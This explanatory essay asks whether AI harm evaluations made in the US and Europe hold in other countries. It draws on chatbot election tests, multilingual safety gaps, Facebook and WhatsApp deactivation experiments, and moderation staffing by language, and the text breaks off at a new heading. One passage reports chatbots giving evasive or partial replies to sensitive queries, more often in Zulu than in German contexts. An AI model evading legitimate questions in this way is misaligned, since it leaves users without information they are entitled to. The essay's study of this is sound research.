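# Do evaluations of AI's societal harms hold in other countries?

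## What a harm evaluation measures, and what it would mean for it to transfer

Companies that build AI chatbots test them before release, and outside researchers test them afterwards, to learn what harm the chatbots could cause. Some harm affects only one user, as when a patient follows bad medical advice. Societal harm is damage to a public or its institutions, as when thousands of voters believe the wrong registration deadline or a rumour sets off violence against a minority. Most tests for societal harm come from teams in the United States and Europe, and most are in English, but people use the chatbots almost everywhere. Anyone who relies on such a test in another country has to judge whether its result holds there.

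A chatbot might pass an English election-safety test and then be released in a country where most people speak one of two other languages, a state broadcaster dominates the news, and much of the remaining news reaches people as forwarded messages on their phones. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of this kind, made up of 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. A model should decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's models, handled 100% of the requests properly, and its Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8% of them properly.

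An election official in the invented country could conclude that the models follow Anthropic's usage policy on elections almost perfectly on the prompts tested, though the company does not state what language those prompts were in. The official would still not know whether the chatbot gives the right polling date in the local languages, or what happens after someone forwards a wrong answer.

Even in the United States, a model that scores well on misuse can still give wrong answers. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on a test of seven live chatbots before the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's rate was about one in three. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may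 have been inactive because part of the test ran through its developer interface, but the nonprofit behind the test said it got comparable results on the web version. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's test counted how often the models handled requests properly under its policy, while the later test counted factual errors in the versions live six months later.

### Evaluations, assessments and kinds of evidence

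A harm evaluation is any structured test or study meant to measure how much harm an AI system does or could do. A risk assessment is a judgement, based on evaluations and other evidence, about whether and how a system may be released. It also requires a standard for how much harm is acceptable, which no test supplies and which countries can set differently.

Societal harm is a fairly broad category. The political and civic harms in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) include election interference, censorship, damage to the working of a nation's institutions, and polarisation.

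The cheapest evidence comes from a fixed test set, a list of prompts that evaluators run through a model before grading its answers, like Anthropic's 600. In expert probing, usually called red-teaming, people or other models look for inputs that produce harmful answers. In an audit, evaluators put questions to the live product, with whatever search tools and filters its users get. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) did this when it collected 2,400 chatbot answers to prompts tailored to ten US states. In experiments on people, researchers give some participants a chatbot, or a particular version of it, and compare their beliefs or behaviour with a control group's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating any single experiment as information about one combination of people, task and system.

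Monitoring after release comes last and relies on complaints, usage logs and incident databases. It should catch what the earlier tests missed. However, Gaikwad (2026) points out in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so a harm that only the Swahili press covers may never be recorded.

### From a harmful answer to a harmed public

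A bad answer on a screen has some way to go before it damages a public. One can write the path as a product:

*H = a × u × s × m × e*

Here *H* is the total harm over some period, and the five factors are these:

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | harmful answers per use | test sets, expert probing, audits |
| *u* | number of uses | company logs, surveys |
| *s* | share of harmful answers that spread | platform data, surveys of what people forward |
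| *m* | share of those that moderation misses | platform records, outside checks |
| *e* | effect per exposure | experiments on people |

A model test measures *a*, and only for the languages, settings and model version tested. The other four factors belong mostly to the country.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. In the source country, where the evaluation took place, people ask 10 million election questions and 1% of the answers are harmful, which makes 100,000 harmful answers. If people pass on 5% of them and moderators miss half of those, 2,500 remain in circulation. If each has a 2% chance of causing someone to lose their vote, 50 votes are lost. In the target country, to which someone wants to apply the result, people ask only 4 million questions, but 3% of the answers are harmful, people pass on 20% of those, and moderators miss 90%. The chance of a lost vote is also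 higher, at 4%, because few other sources correct the error. The result is 864 lost votes, about 17 times as many as in the source country, from fewer than half as many questions.

Now suppose the chatbot behaves identically in both countries, so the test result carries over and *a* is 1% in each. The target country still loses 288 votes, nearly six times as many as the source country.

The product is a way to keep track of the factors, and it simplifies a good deal. It counts one exposure for each surviving message, so when a message reaches a group of 200 people, *s* has to become an average number of exposures, which can exceed one. The chatbot can also mislead a voter directly, without any forwarding. That route needs a separate calculation, with *s* set to one and moderation replaced by the chatbot's own filters. The factors may also depend on one another, since the answers people most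 like to forward may be the ones moderators find hardest to recognise. Slow damage, such as a gradual loss of trust in all news, is hard to measure by counting exposures.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divided evaluation into three layers: what the system produces, what happens when people interact with it, and what it does to the society around it. In their example of misinformation, a test of the first layer can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether the statements deceive anyone depends on who uses the system and how, and whether they damage public knowledge depends on local norms and on institutions that check facts. They therefore treat tests of the first layer as early indicators that are insufficient alone.

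A test can still be valid in its source country even if it doesn't transfer to others. Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and the calibration was sound for that group. But the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

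### Three local conditions

Three features of a country most strongly influence the factors that a model test leaves out, and one of these features also changes the factor that the test measures.

Media structure is the set of outlets, platforms, messaging apps, owners and censors through which people in a country get information. It bears mainly on *s* and *e*. A false polling date does less damage where a trusted election commission and several newspapers correct it the same day. State control could reduce the harm if censors stop a rumour, or increase it if people who distrust the official broadcaster believe a chatbot more readily. Press freedom is therefore a possible effect modifier, a local condition that changes the size or even the direction of an effect. The record of social media gives reason to expect such differences.

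Language coverage is how well a system and its safeguards work in a given language, including its dialects and mixed speech, so it changes *a* itself. Gaikwad put 75 harmful prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights, and got no unsafe answers in English. The same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%). Software translated the prompts and graded the answers, so the gap between English and the other languages is more trustworthy than the exact rate. Poor coverage can also make a system too cautious. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 12 countries on sensitive queries and found evasive or partial replies in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones.

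Moderation capacity is the staff, software and local knowledge available to find and handle harmful content, and it determines *m*. Evidence on it is thin where it would be most useful. Chala (2026), who studied hate-speech detection in Ethiopia's Amharic and Afan Oromo online spaces, notes that most findings on AI-assisted moderation come from Western languages and contexts. There is also reason to expect *a* and *m* to rise together, because a shortage of digital text in a language weakens both the chatbot's safeguards and the platforms' detection software. Since *a* and *m* are multiplied together, the two increases would compound.

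### Four grades of transfer

Transfer means that a result from the source country also holds in the target country. People who disagree about whether an evaluation "generalises" often have different claims in mind, and four are worth separating:

- Same direction: what raises harm in the source country also raises it in the target country.
- Same size: the number itself carries over, within a stated margin.
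- Same ranking: the models line up in the same order from safest to least safe.
- Same release decision: a person applying the same rule to local results would reach the same verdict.

The first two correspond to Egami and Hartman's distinction, in social-science experiments, between generalising the sign of an effect and generalising its size, described in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024).

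Even the direction of a result can fail to transfer. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), English was the least safe language for 19 to 22 of 61 model configurations, depending on how the researchers set up the comparison, although many people would assume that chatbots are safest in English.

In a 2024 audit of three chatbots, the order of strictness was roughly the same in English and German, but one chatbot's block rate differed greatly between the two. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked the chatbots about that year's European Parliament and US presidential elections and recorded how often a safeguard blocked the answer. Google's Gemini blocked 98% of the election prompts across five languages, and OpenAI's ChatGPT blocked very few. Microsoft's Copilot blocked 96% of prompts about the US election in English and 20% in German.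 ChatGPT was therefore the least strict in both languages, while Gemini was about level with Copilot in English and far stricter in German. A buyer could have used the English results to narrow the choice of strictest product to Gemini and Copilot, which were nearly tied, but a regulator who used Copilot's English figure as an estimate for German speakers would have overestimated its block rate by a factor of almost five.

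The audit is a limited example because the researchers worked largely from the Netherlands, through Dutch internet addresses, so it tests the effect of language more than the effect of country. A high blocking rate also has a drawback, since it stops harmless questions along with risky ones. When the researchers repeated part of the test three months later, Copilot's rate had dropped from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, and all four languages they retested stood near 30%. The English rate had become a good estimate of the rates in the other three languages because the English safeguard had weakened.

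Newer results on ranking are mixed. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on a four-language set that includes English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score a perfect 1.00 on both, and Mistral Large comes last on both. Models in between change places. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, falls from 0.65 to 0.53 and from sixth place to a tie for tenth. Because English makes up a quarter of the larger set, the model's drop on the other three languages alone must be closer to 0.16. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used prompts written separately for each country in *XL-SafetyBench* and found pairs of models whose order reverses between the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

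The release decision depends on the limit as well as the scores. The invented chatbot gave harmful answers 1% of the time in the source country and 3% in the target country. If the rule allows up to 5%, the chatbot is approved in both countries, so the decision transfers even though the rate has tripled. If the rule allows only 2%, the chatbot is approved in the source country and rejected in the target country. A rough estimate of the rate is enough when the rate is far from the limit, but when it is close, a small local difference can change the decision. Someone who needs only the decision may therefore need less evidence than someone who needs the rate itself, provided the rule is about harmful answers. A decision based on lost votes would depend on all five factors.

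### Who evaluates social impacts, and what they leave out

Weidinger and colleagues (2023) surveyed evaluations of generative AI and found that they concentrated on what models produce, with few covering human interaction or society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey, covering 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It also includes ten interviews with people at companies and nonprofits that develop models.

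The team scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly) on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because developers' reports scored zero on any topic they left out, while the team found third-party evaluations by searching for studies of each topic. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is.

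The counts of missing topics are harder to explain away. Of the 186 release reports, half had nothing on sensitive content, 67% had nothing on bias, 83% nothing on privacy and 92% nothing on moderation labour. Sixty-five percent had nothing on unequal performance, the heading under which a gap between languages would appear. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that such evaluations often happen only when they help a product gain users or bear directly on business results, or when regulation requires them.

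Third-party evaluators fill some of these gaps, but unevenly. They give most of their attention to American models and then to Chinese ones, which Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to popularity. A country whose public relies on a lesser-known local model will find little outside work on it. The evidence is also mostly limited to English. Choi and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, over 90% of which ignored other languages.

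Reuel and colleagues also excluded evaluations of effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these effects depend on how and where a system is used. Misinformation is not among their seven topics. Their count therefore covers reporting on *a* and the costs of building a model, but cannot show how often anyone measures *s*, *m* or *e*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators supply some of this missing information by stating which populations and settings a test represents poorly and where the link between a score and real consequences is uncertain.

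## How the effects of social media differ between countries

Social media is the best available precedent for how a chatbot's false answers might spread and affect people, which chatbot tests don't measure. Within about a decade, smartphones brought Facebook, WhatsApp and similar services to most of the world in much the same form, while countries' newspapers, censors and political parties remained very different. If the same service has different effects in two countries, differences between the countries are a likely explanation, although platforms also moderate content less in some places than in others.

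Researchers have used this spread in two main ways. Some followed public opinion as mobile internet reached one region after another, so their results include the effect on people who never went online but heard the news from a neighbour. Others paid randomly chosen people to stop using a platform for a few weeks, which isolates the effect on one user while everyone else keeps using it. Both methods measure the combined effect of weeks or years of use, so neither directly measures *e*, the effect of a single exposure.

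### Mobile internet and confidence in government

The widest comparison, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020), covers 116 countries. It matches maps of 3G coverage with the answers that 840,537 people gave to the Gallup World Poll between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first generation of mobile networks on which people could browse freely and watch or upload video, and it helped social media grow quickly. Because operators reached different regions of a country in different years, the study could compare changes in opinion in regions that gained coverage with changes over the same period in regions that did not have it yet.

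In the average region, 39% of the population gained access over the decade. The researchers estimate that this lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought government corruption was widespread by 1.4 points, from 77%.

Several checks suggest that operators did not just happen to build networks where people were already losing faith in the government. Coverage in one year did not predict approval the year before. Where coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year, approval was steady beforehand and dropped afterwards. Approval was, if anything, slightly higher where there was more coverage from the older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet.

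Lightning damages equipment and slows the building of networks, which creates differences in coverage that have nothing to do with politics. A comparison based on these differences also showed a drop in approval. In poorer countries, where lightning slowed construction most, the drop was about 2.5 times as large as in the ordinary comparison for the same countries. This may be because people in the regions most affected by lightning knew less about politics to begin with and so had more to learn. Errors in the coverage data could also explain the gap.

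The effect of 3G on government approval differed greatly between countries. 3G had no effect on approval where governments censored the internet, even though it increased internet access there too. Approval fell in countries with uncensored internet, and it fell further if the government controlled the newspapers and television. In the eight least corrupt countries (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), approval rose.

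Guriev and colleagues explain these differences by what people learn. Voters have some belief about how honest their government is and adjust it when they learn something new. If state television has always flattered the government, voters who get their first independent news on a phone have a lot to correct. Voters learn less from their phones where newspapers already report scandals, and nothing new where censors filter the internet as well as the press. A Danish voter who reads about corruption in other countries may even decide that the Danish government is better than they had assumed.

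Evidence on actual corruption supports this account. Corruption incidents raised perceived corruption more in regions with 3G than in regions without it. The difference was larger in countries with little corruption overall, where another scandal was bigger news.

The effect of mobile internet on confidence in the government therefore depends on a country's media structure, and the level of corruption can reverse it. Someone who measured the effect in Switzerland and applied the result to a country with a state-controlled press and an open internet would expect confidence to rise, when it would probably fall.

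The evidence on censorship is weaker than the evidence on 3G, because governments choose whether to censor and may be more likely to do it when they are already unpopular. The researchers calculate that this would make the difference between free and censored internet look smaller than it really is, so it can't easily explain the result. A harder problem is that every country in the sample that censored the internet also had above-median censorship of the press, so the data can't show what a censored internet would do alongside a free press.

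Lower approval is also not a societal harm in itself, since people who learn that their ministers take bribes are better informed and can vote accordingly. The results for Europe are more ambiguous. Across 102 parliamentary elections in 33 democracies, the decade's expansion of 3G reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. If voters had only become better informed, one would expect some of them to move to the non-populist opposition. The researchers lacked the data to test systematically whether false stories also played a part.

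### Autocracies and established democracies

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covered 496 articles and found that effects depend on the political system. Studies in autocracies and emerging democracies often found that people who used digital media took more part in politics and consumed more information. Falling political trust, growing populism and growing polarisation were more pronounced in established democracies. *How dangerous is digital media for democracy?*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the review, places the benefits mainly in South America, Africa and Asia, and the harms more in Europe and the United States.

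This pattern makes sense if digital media matter most where they provide something people lacked before. In countries where the state runs the news, they give people outside reporting and a way to organise. They add less of either where people already had free newspapers and could join any party they liked. Their main effect there may be to provide an audience for politicians who had little access to the older media.

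However, the review and the 3G study are hard to reconcile on trust. The review found the loss of trust mainly in established democracies, but Guriev and colleagues found larger losses where the press was censored and a gain in eight countries, all established democracies. This may be partly because "established democracy" is too broad a category, since it covers both Denmark and countries with much more corruption. The studies in the review also differ in what they compare, and an outcome can look typical of a region because researchers there study it more. To predict how social media will affect trust in a target country, I would not rely on the type of government alone, since corruption and censorship seem at least as important to check.

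The same change can also count as a harm in one country but not in another. The institute's summary makes a political judgement when it describes political mobilisation and declining trust in institutions as beneficial in emerging democracies and possibly destabilising in established ones.

Much of the evidence in the review is correlational, which is a serious weakness on this subject. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) applied standard non-experimental methods to the same American users as its experiment. The non-experimental results differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions.

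### Paying people to leave Facebook

In a deactivation experiment, researchers avoid this problem by paying randomly chosen people to leave a platform or limit their use of it, and comparing them with people who keep using it as before. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should otherwise be alike. Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. An improvement of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

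Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues ran an influential experiment of this kind around the 2018 midterm elections in the United States. Participants who gave up Facebook for a month became slightly happier and less polarised in their political views, though their dislike of the other party did not clearly change. Their knowledge of the news was also 0.19 standard deviations lower.

The 2020 experiment was about 20 times larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% of users to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. They offered the others $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found little or no effect on people's political views, their opinion of opposing parties or their beliefs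 about election fraud. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations in the Facebook group and 0.041 in the Instagram group, though the Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

The effect on polarisation therefore didn't reliably carry over from one American election to the next. When results from two countries differ, the difference may be due mostly to the year, the kind of election or the design of the study, rather than to the countries themselves.

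In an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook had lower regard for other ethnic groups than people who stayed, by 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted that those who left would feel more warmly towards these groups. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment, which took place in July 2019, during the week when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. The final sample had 159 people who left Facebook and 194 who stayed.

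The likely explanation is that people who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, that means talking about the war mostly with one's own side, and Facebook may have been one of the few places where they heard from anyone else. When the researchers split the sample, the effect appeared only among people in the less diverse towns. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and each half of the sample was small. More people had also dropped out of the group that left Facebook than out of the comparison group.

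Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the Bosnian experiment in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided. Unlike in Bosnia, they found no detectable overall effect on attitudes towards the other group. Among the people who took part in 2021, though, the effect again depended on how mixed their offline networks were. The role of offline networks may therefore hold across countries even when the average effect does not. If later studies confirm this, the degree of ethnic segregation in a third country could help predict Facebook's effect there.

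The 2018 American study had measured divisions between parties and the Bosnian one divisions between ethnic groups, so it was unclear whether their results differed because of the country or the type of division. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, measured both types of division in France. They recruited 2,246 Facebook users before the 2022 presidential election and offered about half of them 80 euros to deactivate their accounts. Deactivation changed neither hostility between parties nor feelings towards citizens of North African and other African backgrounds. Well-being rose by 0.05 standard deviations and knowledge of political news fell by 0.07. People who left Facebook became worse at recognising true headlines, but their belief in false ones stayed the same.

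The main results of the five Facebook experiments, in standard deviations where available, were as follows:

| Country and year | News knowledge | Well-being | Attitudes towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | −0.19 | slightly better | political views less polarised, dislike of the other party not clearly changed |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | −0.27 | +0.18, borderline | −0.24, towards other ethnic groups |
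| United States, 2020 | no clear change | +0.060 | little or no change |
| Cyprus, published 2023 | possible fall, in the 2021 group only | less anxiety | no clear change overall |
| France, 2022 | −0.07 | +0.05 | no change |

These experiments are some of the best evidence that findings carry over to other countries. People who left Facebook felt a little better in every experiment, and none found that they learned more about the news. Arceneaux and colleagues pooled their results with those of earlier experiments and found that leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, lowered political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations, and had an effect on polarisation centred on zero. The effects on well-being and political knowledge had the same direction in France and Bosnia as in the 2018 American results.

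The size of the effect was less consistent across countries, with the loss of news knowledge almost four times as large in Bosnia as in France. Asimovic and colleagues suggest that a week is too short for people to find other sources of news. Media structure could be another reason. By one measure of market share, Facebook had 99% of the Bosnian social media market at the time and 51% of the American market, so a Bosnian who left Facebook had fewer other platforms to turn to.

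### WhatsApp in Brazil, India and South Africa

In much of the world, misinformation often reaches people through messaging apps, especially WhatsApp. Asking people to give up WhatsApp completely raises ethical problems, so researchers have asked them to limit their use instead. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) reduced people's exposure to multimedia content on the app in Brazil in the weeks before the 2022 presidential election.

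CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment*, a list of such studies from a New York University research centre, reports that participants recalled significantly fewer of the false rumours that circulated during the campaign. But they became no better at telling true claims from false ones, and neither their political polarisation nor their well-being changed significantly.

The experiment thus separates exposure to false rumours from belief in them, two steps by which rumours can lead to harm. The restriction reduced how often people saw false rumours, but this made no measurable difference to what they believed over a few weeks. That is consistent with a small value of *e* for most people, but the experiment provides little evidence about rare, serious effects. If a rumour persuaded one person in 10,000 to join a violent mob, a survey of 2,000 people would probably include nobody who had joined, but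 there could be thousands of such people in a country the size of Brazil.

*Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* (Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to three countries that held elections in 2024. The final sample had 825 people in Brazil, 742 in South Africa and 653 in India. For four weeks before the vote, some participants avoided photos, videos and other media on WhatsApp, while others kept to a short daily time limit (ten minutes, according to the abstract). Both groups saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion, but also less political news. Their political attitudes did not shift. This time their well-being improved, particularly among those who spent more time on offline activities.

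A few weeks of lower exposure did not change political attitudes in India, even though Indian voters rely more on WhatsApp. This matches the results from France and from the United States in 2020, despite large differences in wealth, language and media. These experiments changed the habits of scattered individuals while their friends and relatives went on as before, so they can't show what would happen if rumours became rarer across a whole town.

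### Young people's well-being

Western evidence on social media and the well-being of individual users would probably overstate the damage elsewhere. Individual well-being is not a societal harm, but researchers have compared it across many countries. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, uses a 2022 survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries. Teenagers used the internet in very similar ways everywhere. In all regions, heavy users of social media, games and casual browsing were less satisfied with their lives than light users, but the difference was larger in the United Kingdom, Ireland and the rest of Western Europe.

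Gallup's surveys of the wider population show a similar pattern. Having a phone with internet access was associated with higher life evaluations in every region except the one comprising the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In those four countries, the average life evaluation of people under 25 fell by 0.81 points on a ten-point scale between 2006–2011 and 2020–2025. In Latin America it rose by 0.26 points, although about 90% of young people there were using social media by 2022. A Mexican regulator who relied on US trends would expect a decline that did not happen in Latin America as a whole.

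These are correlations, and Helliwell and colleagues don't claim they are causal. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time online because they are unhappy. The survey of 15-year-olds also has no life-satisfaction data for the four countries with the steepest decline, so the researchers used the British and Irish pattern to estimate how much social media could explain in the United States. By that estimate, heavier use accounts for only 8% of the extra decline among American girls and 5% among boys.

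Correlations like those in the Latin American data can be misleading. In a 2021 Mexican survey, people who used WhatsApp more often were happier and had fewer mental health problems. Yet in the experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa, people who restricted their WhatsApp use reported better well-being. Sociable people may be both happier and more active on WhatsApp, or the app may be less pleasant before an election. If different kinds of people use a platform heavily in different countries, that could also explain some of the regional differences.

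### Too few countries, and a different technology

A much larger experiment should improve the evidence. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to reduce their social media use for two weeks. The team will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups and well-being, and examine how the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. The journal *Nature* accepted the study in principle before the main data collection, scheduled for 2026. The team has completed a pilot with 894 people in three countries but has withheld the results so that academics and members of the public can predict the outcome first.

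Even this experiment will give only rough estimates for any one country. It averages about 350 participants per country, nearly the same as in Bosnia, where the margin of error was about ±0.2 standard deviations. The pooled effects of leaving Facebook are less than half as large as that margin. The worldwide average should be much more precise, but comparisons between types of country will be based on 23 countries.

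It is also hard to tell which national trait changes an effect, because rich countries are more often democratic, with freer newspapers and less corruption. The 23-country team chose to compare countries mainly by income, inequality and democracy, none of which directly measures the censorship or corruption that mattered in the 3G study. The studies also measured different outcomes. "Polarisation" meant feelings about parties in the United States and about ethnic groups in Bosnia, so a difference between the two results may not reflect a difference between the countries.

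Chatbots also differ from social media in ways that affect which findings are likely to apply to them. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute Facebook users' greater knowledge of politics to news that reaches them through friends even if they never look for it. A chatbot mostly answers questions, so it may teach little about politics to people who never ask about it. The proposed explanation for the Bosnian result is contact with people from other ethnic groups, which a conversation with a chatbot does not involve.

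The explanation for the 3G results seems more likely to apply to chatbots, because it depends on whether people gain a source of information that their government does not control. A chatbot could be such a source in a country with a state-controlled press, and might change opinions there more than in Denmark. But if the government can block the chatbot or shape its answers, the country is more like those that censored the internet, where 3G had no effect on approval of the government.

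## Moderation and language coverage in different countries

Platforms catch some harmful posts before many people see them, and the share they catch varies by language and country. The share they miss is the factor *m* in *H = a × u × s × m × e*. Facebook applies the same filters and reviewers to a false claim copied from a chatbot as to any other post, so evidence about social media moderation also applies to AI-written text.

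### Myanmar and Ethiopia

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove much of the Rohingya population, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where many users knew hardly any other part of the internet, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. The investigators themselves had reported a post to Facebook that targeted a human rights defender for supposedly cooperating with them, and Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

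A human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR also concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Facebook had too few reviewers who could read Burmese. Its software also had trouble processing Burmese text, because many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding for Burmese letters that differs from the international standard. Local civil society groups often had to find dangerous messages themselves and report them to the company through personal contacts.

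The UN mission did not measure how much of the violence Facebook caused, and called for an independent investigation into this. Better moderation might not have stopped an army that was already planning an attack. But *m* was very high in Myanmar, and *e* may have been high too, since decades of censorship had left people with few trusted sources to correct rumours.

Internal documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 revealed similar gaps in Ethiopia, which was then in a civil war. In 2020, Facebook had no software to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of the country's most widely spoken languages. The documents also indicated that most of the budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although most users lived elsewhere. Facebook replied that this comparison left out its outside fact-checkers, who were mostly outside the United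 States.

### Moderators per language

Better staffing figures now exist for Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to society and to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 635 reviewers for German, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish.

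Dividing these numbers by Facebook's monthly users in the countries where each language is dominant gives only a rough measure of capacity, because the reviewers also cover Instagram.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users (millions) | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 | 24 |
| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 37.1 | 17 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 | 9 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 | 6 |
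| Danish | 23 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 | 3 |

Wealth does not explain these differences well, since Denmark is much richer than Croatia and has about a fifth as many reviewers per user.

A shortage of reviewers matters most for the content most likely to set off violence against a group, because that content depends most on people who can read it. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million ordinary Facebook posts and other items in the EU, and software accounted for 81% of those removals. The share was 99% for spam and 49% for hateful conduct, but only 11% for violence and incitement. For material such as nudity, Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who can judge it without knowing the language.

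Meta also publishes the share of automatic removals that it later reverses, which ranges from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate is 6.3% in Irish, which has no reviewers, and 18.5% in German, which has hundreds. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate, or that few people appeal and nobody checks the removals. The rate leaves out harmful posts that the software never removed, so it can't be used to estimate *m*.

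Comparing the number of moderators with the amount of content would be more informative than comparing it with the number of users. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* does this for X and YouTube. It combines the platforms' reports from 2023 and 2024 with estimates of how much people post in each language. For the same amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. On X, Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian.

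The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, a trade-press account of the study, reports that 16 million EU users of X, or 14%, had no moderator for their national language. That probably overstates the gap somewhat, since many of these users also post in other languages. On the other hand, English coverage is only a relative benchmark, because nobody outside X knows whether its 27 moderators per million daily English posts are enough.

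These counts go out of date quickly. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 to about 5,900 between its two 2026 transparency reports. Meta had earlier outlined plans to replace human moderators with AI systems. The loss of staff may do little damage if the new systems work well in every language, but staffing figures don't measure how well those systems work.

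Most platforms give moderator counts only for EU languages, so evidence about other countries has to come from other kinds of research. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, by the American nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, compares content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. All four are low-resource languages, meaning developers have little text to train software on, even though tens of millions of people speak Tamil and Kiswahili. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed users, digital rights advocates, language activists and company representatives in South Asia, North and East Africa, and South America.

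Counting moderators by language can also hide poor coverage of some dialects. The nonprofit's report on North Africa, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), attributes moderation problems to unrepresentative training data and a poor understanding of the cultural nuances that give words their meaning. A platform with hundreds of Arabic-speaking moderators from Egypt and the Gulf could still misjudge posts from Morocco.

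Tamil speakers live mainly in India and Sri Lanka, which have different politics, so a reviewer who knows Tamil politics in India may miss a threat that refers to Sri Lanka's civil war. For the Tamil report, which Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* summarises, researchers surveyed 147 frequent social media users from the two countries and interviewed 17 moderators, company staff and digital rights workers. These studies can show what goes wrong and why, but their samples are too small to estimate *m* for either country.

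### Hate speech detectors on real posts

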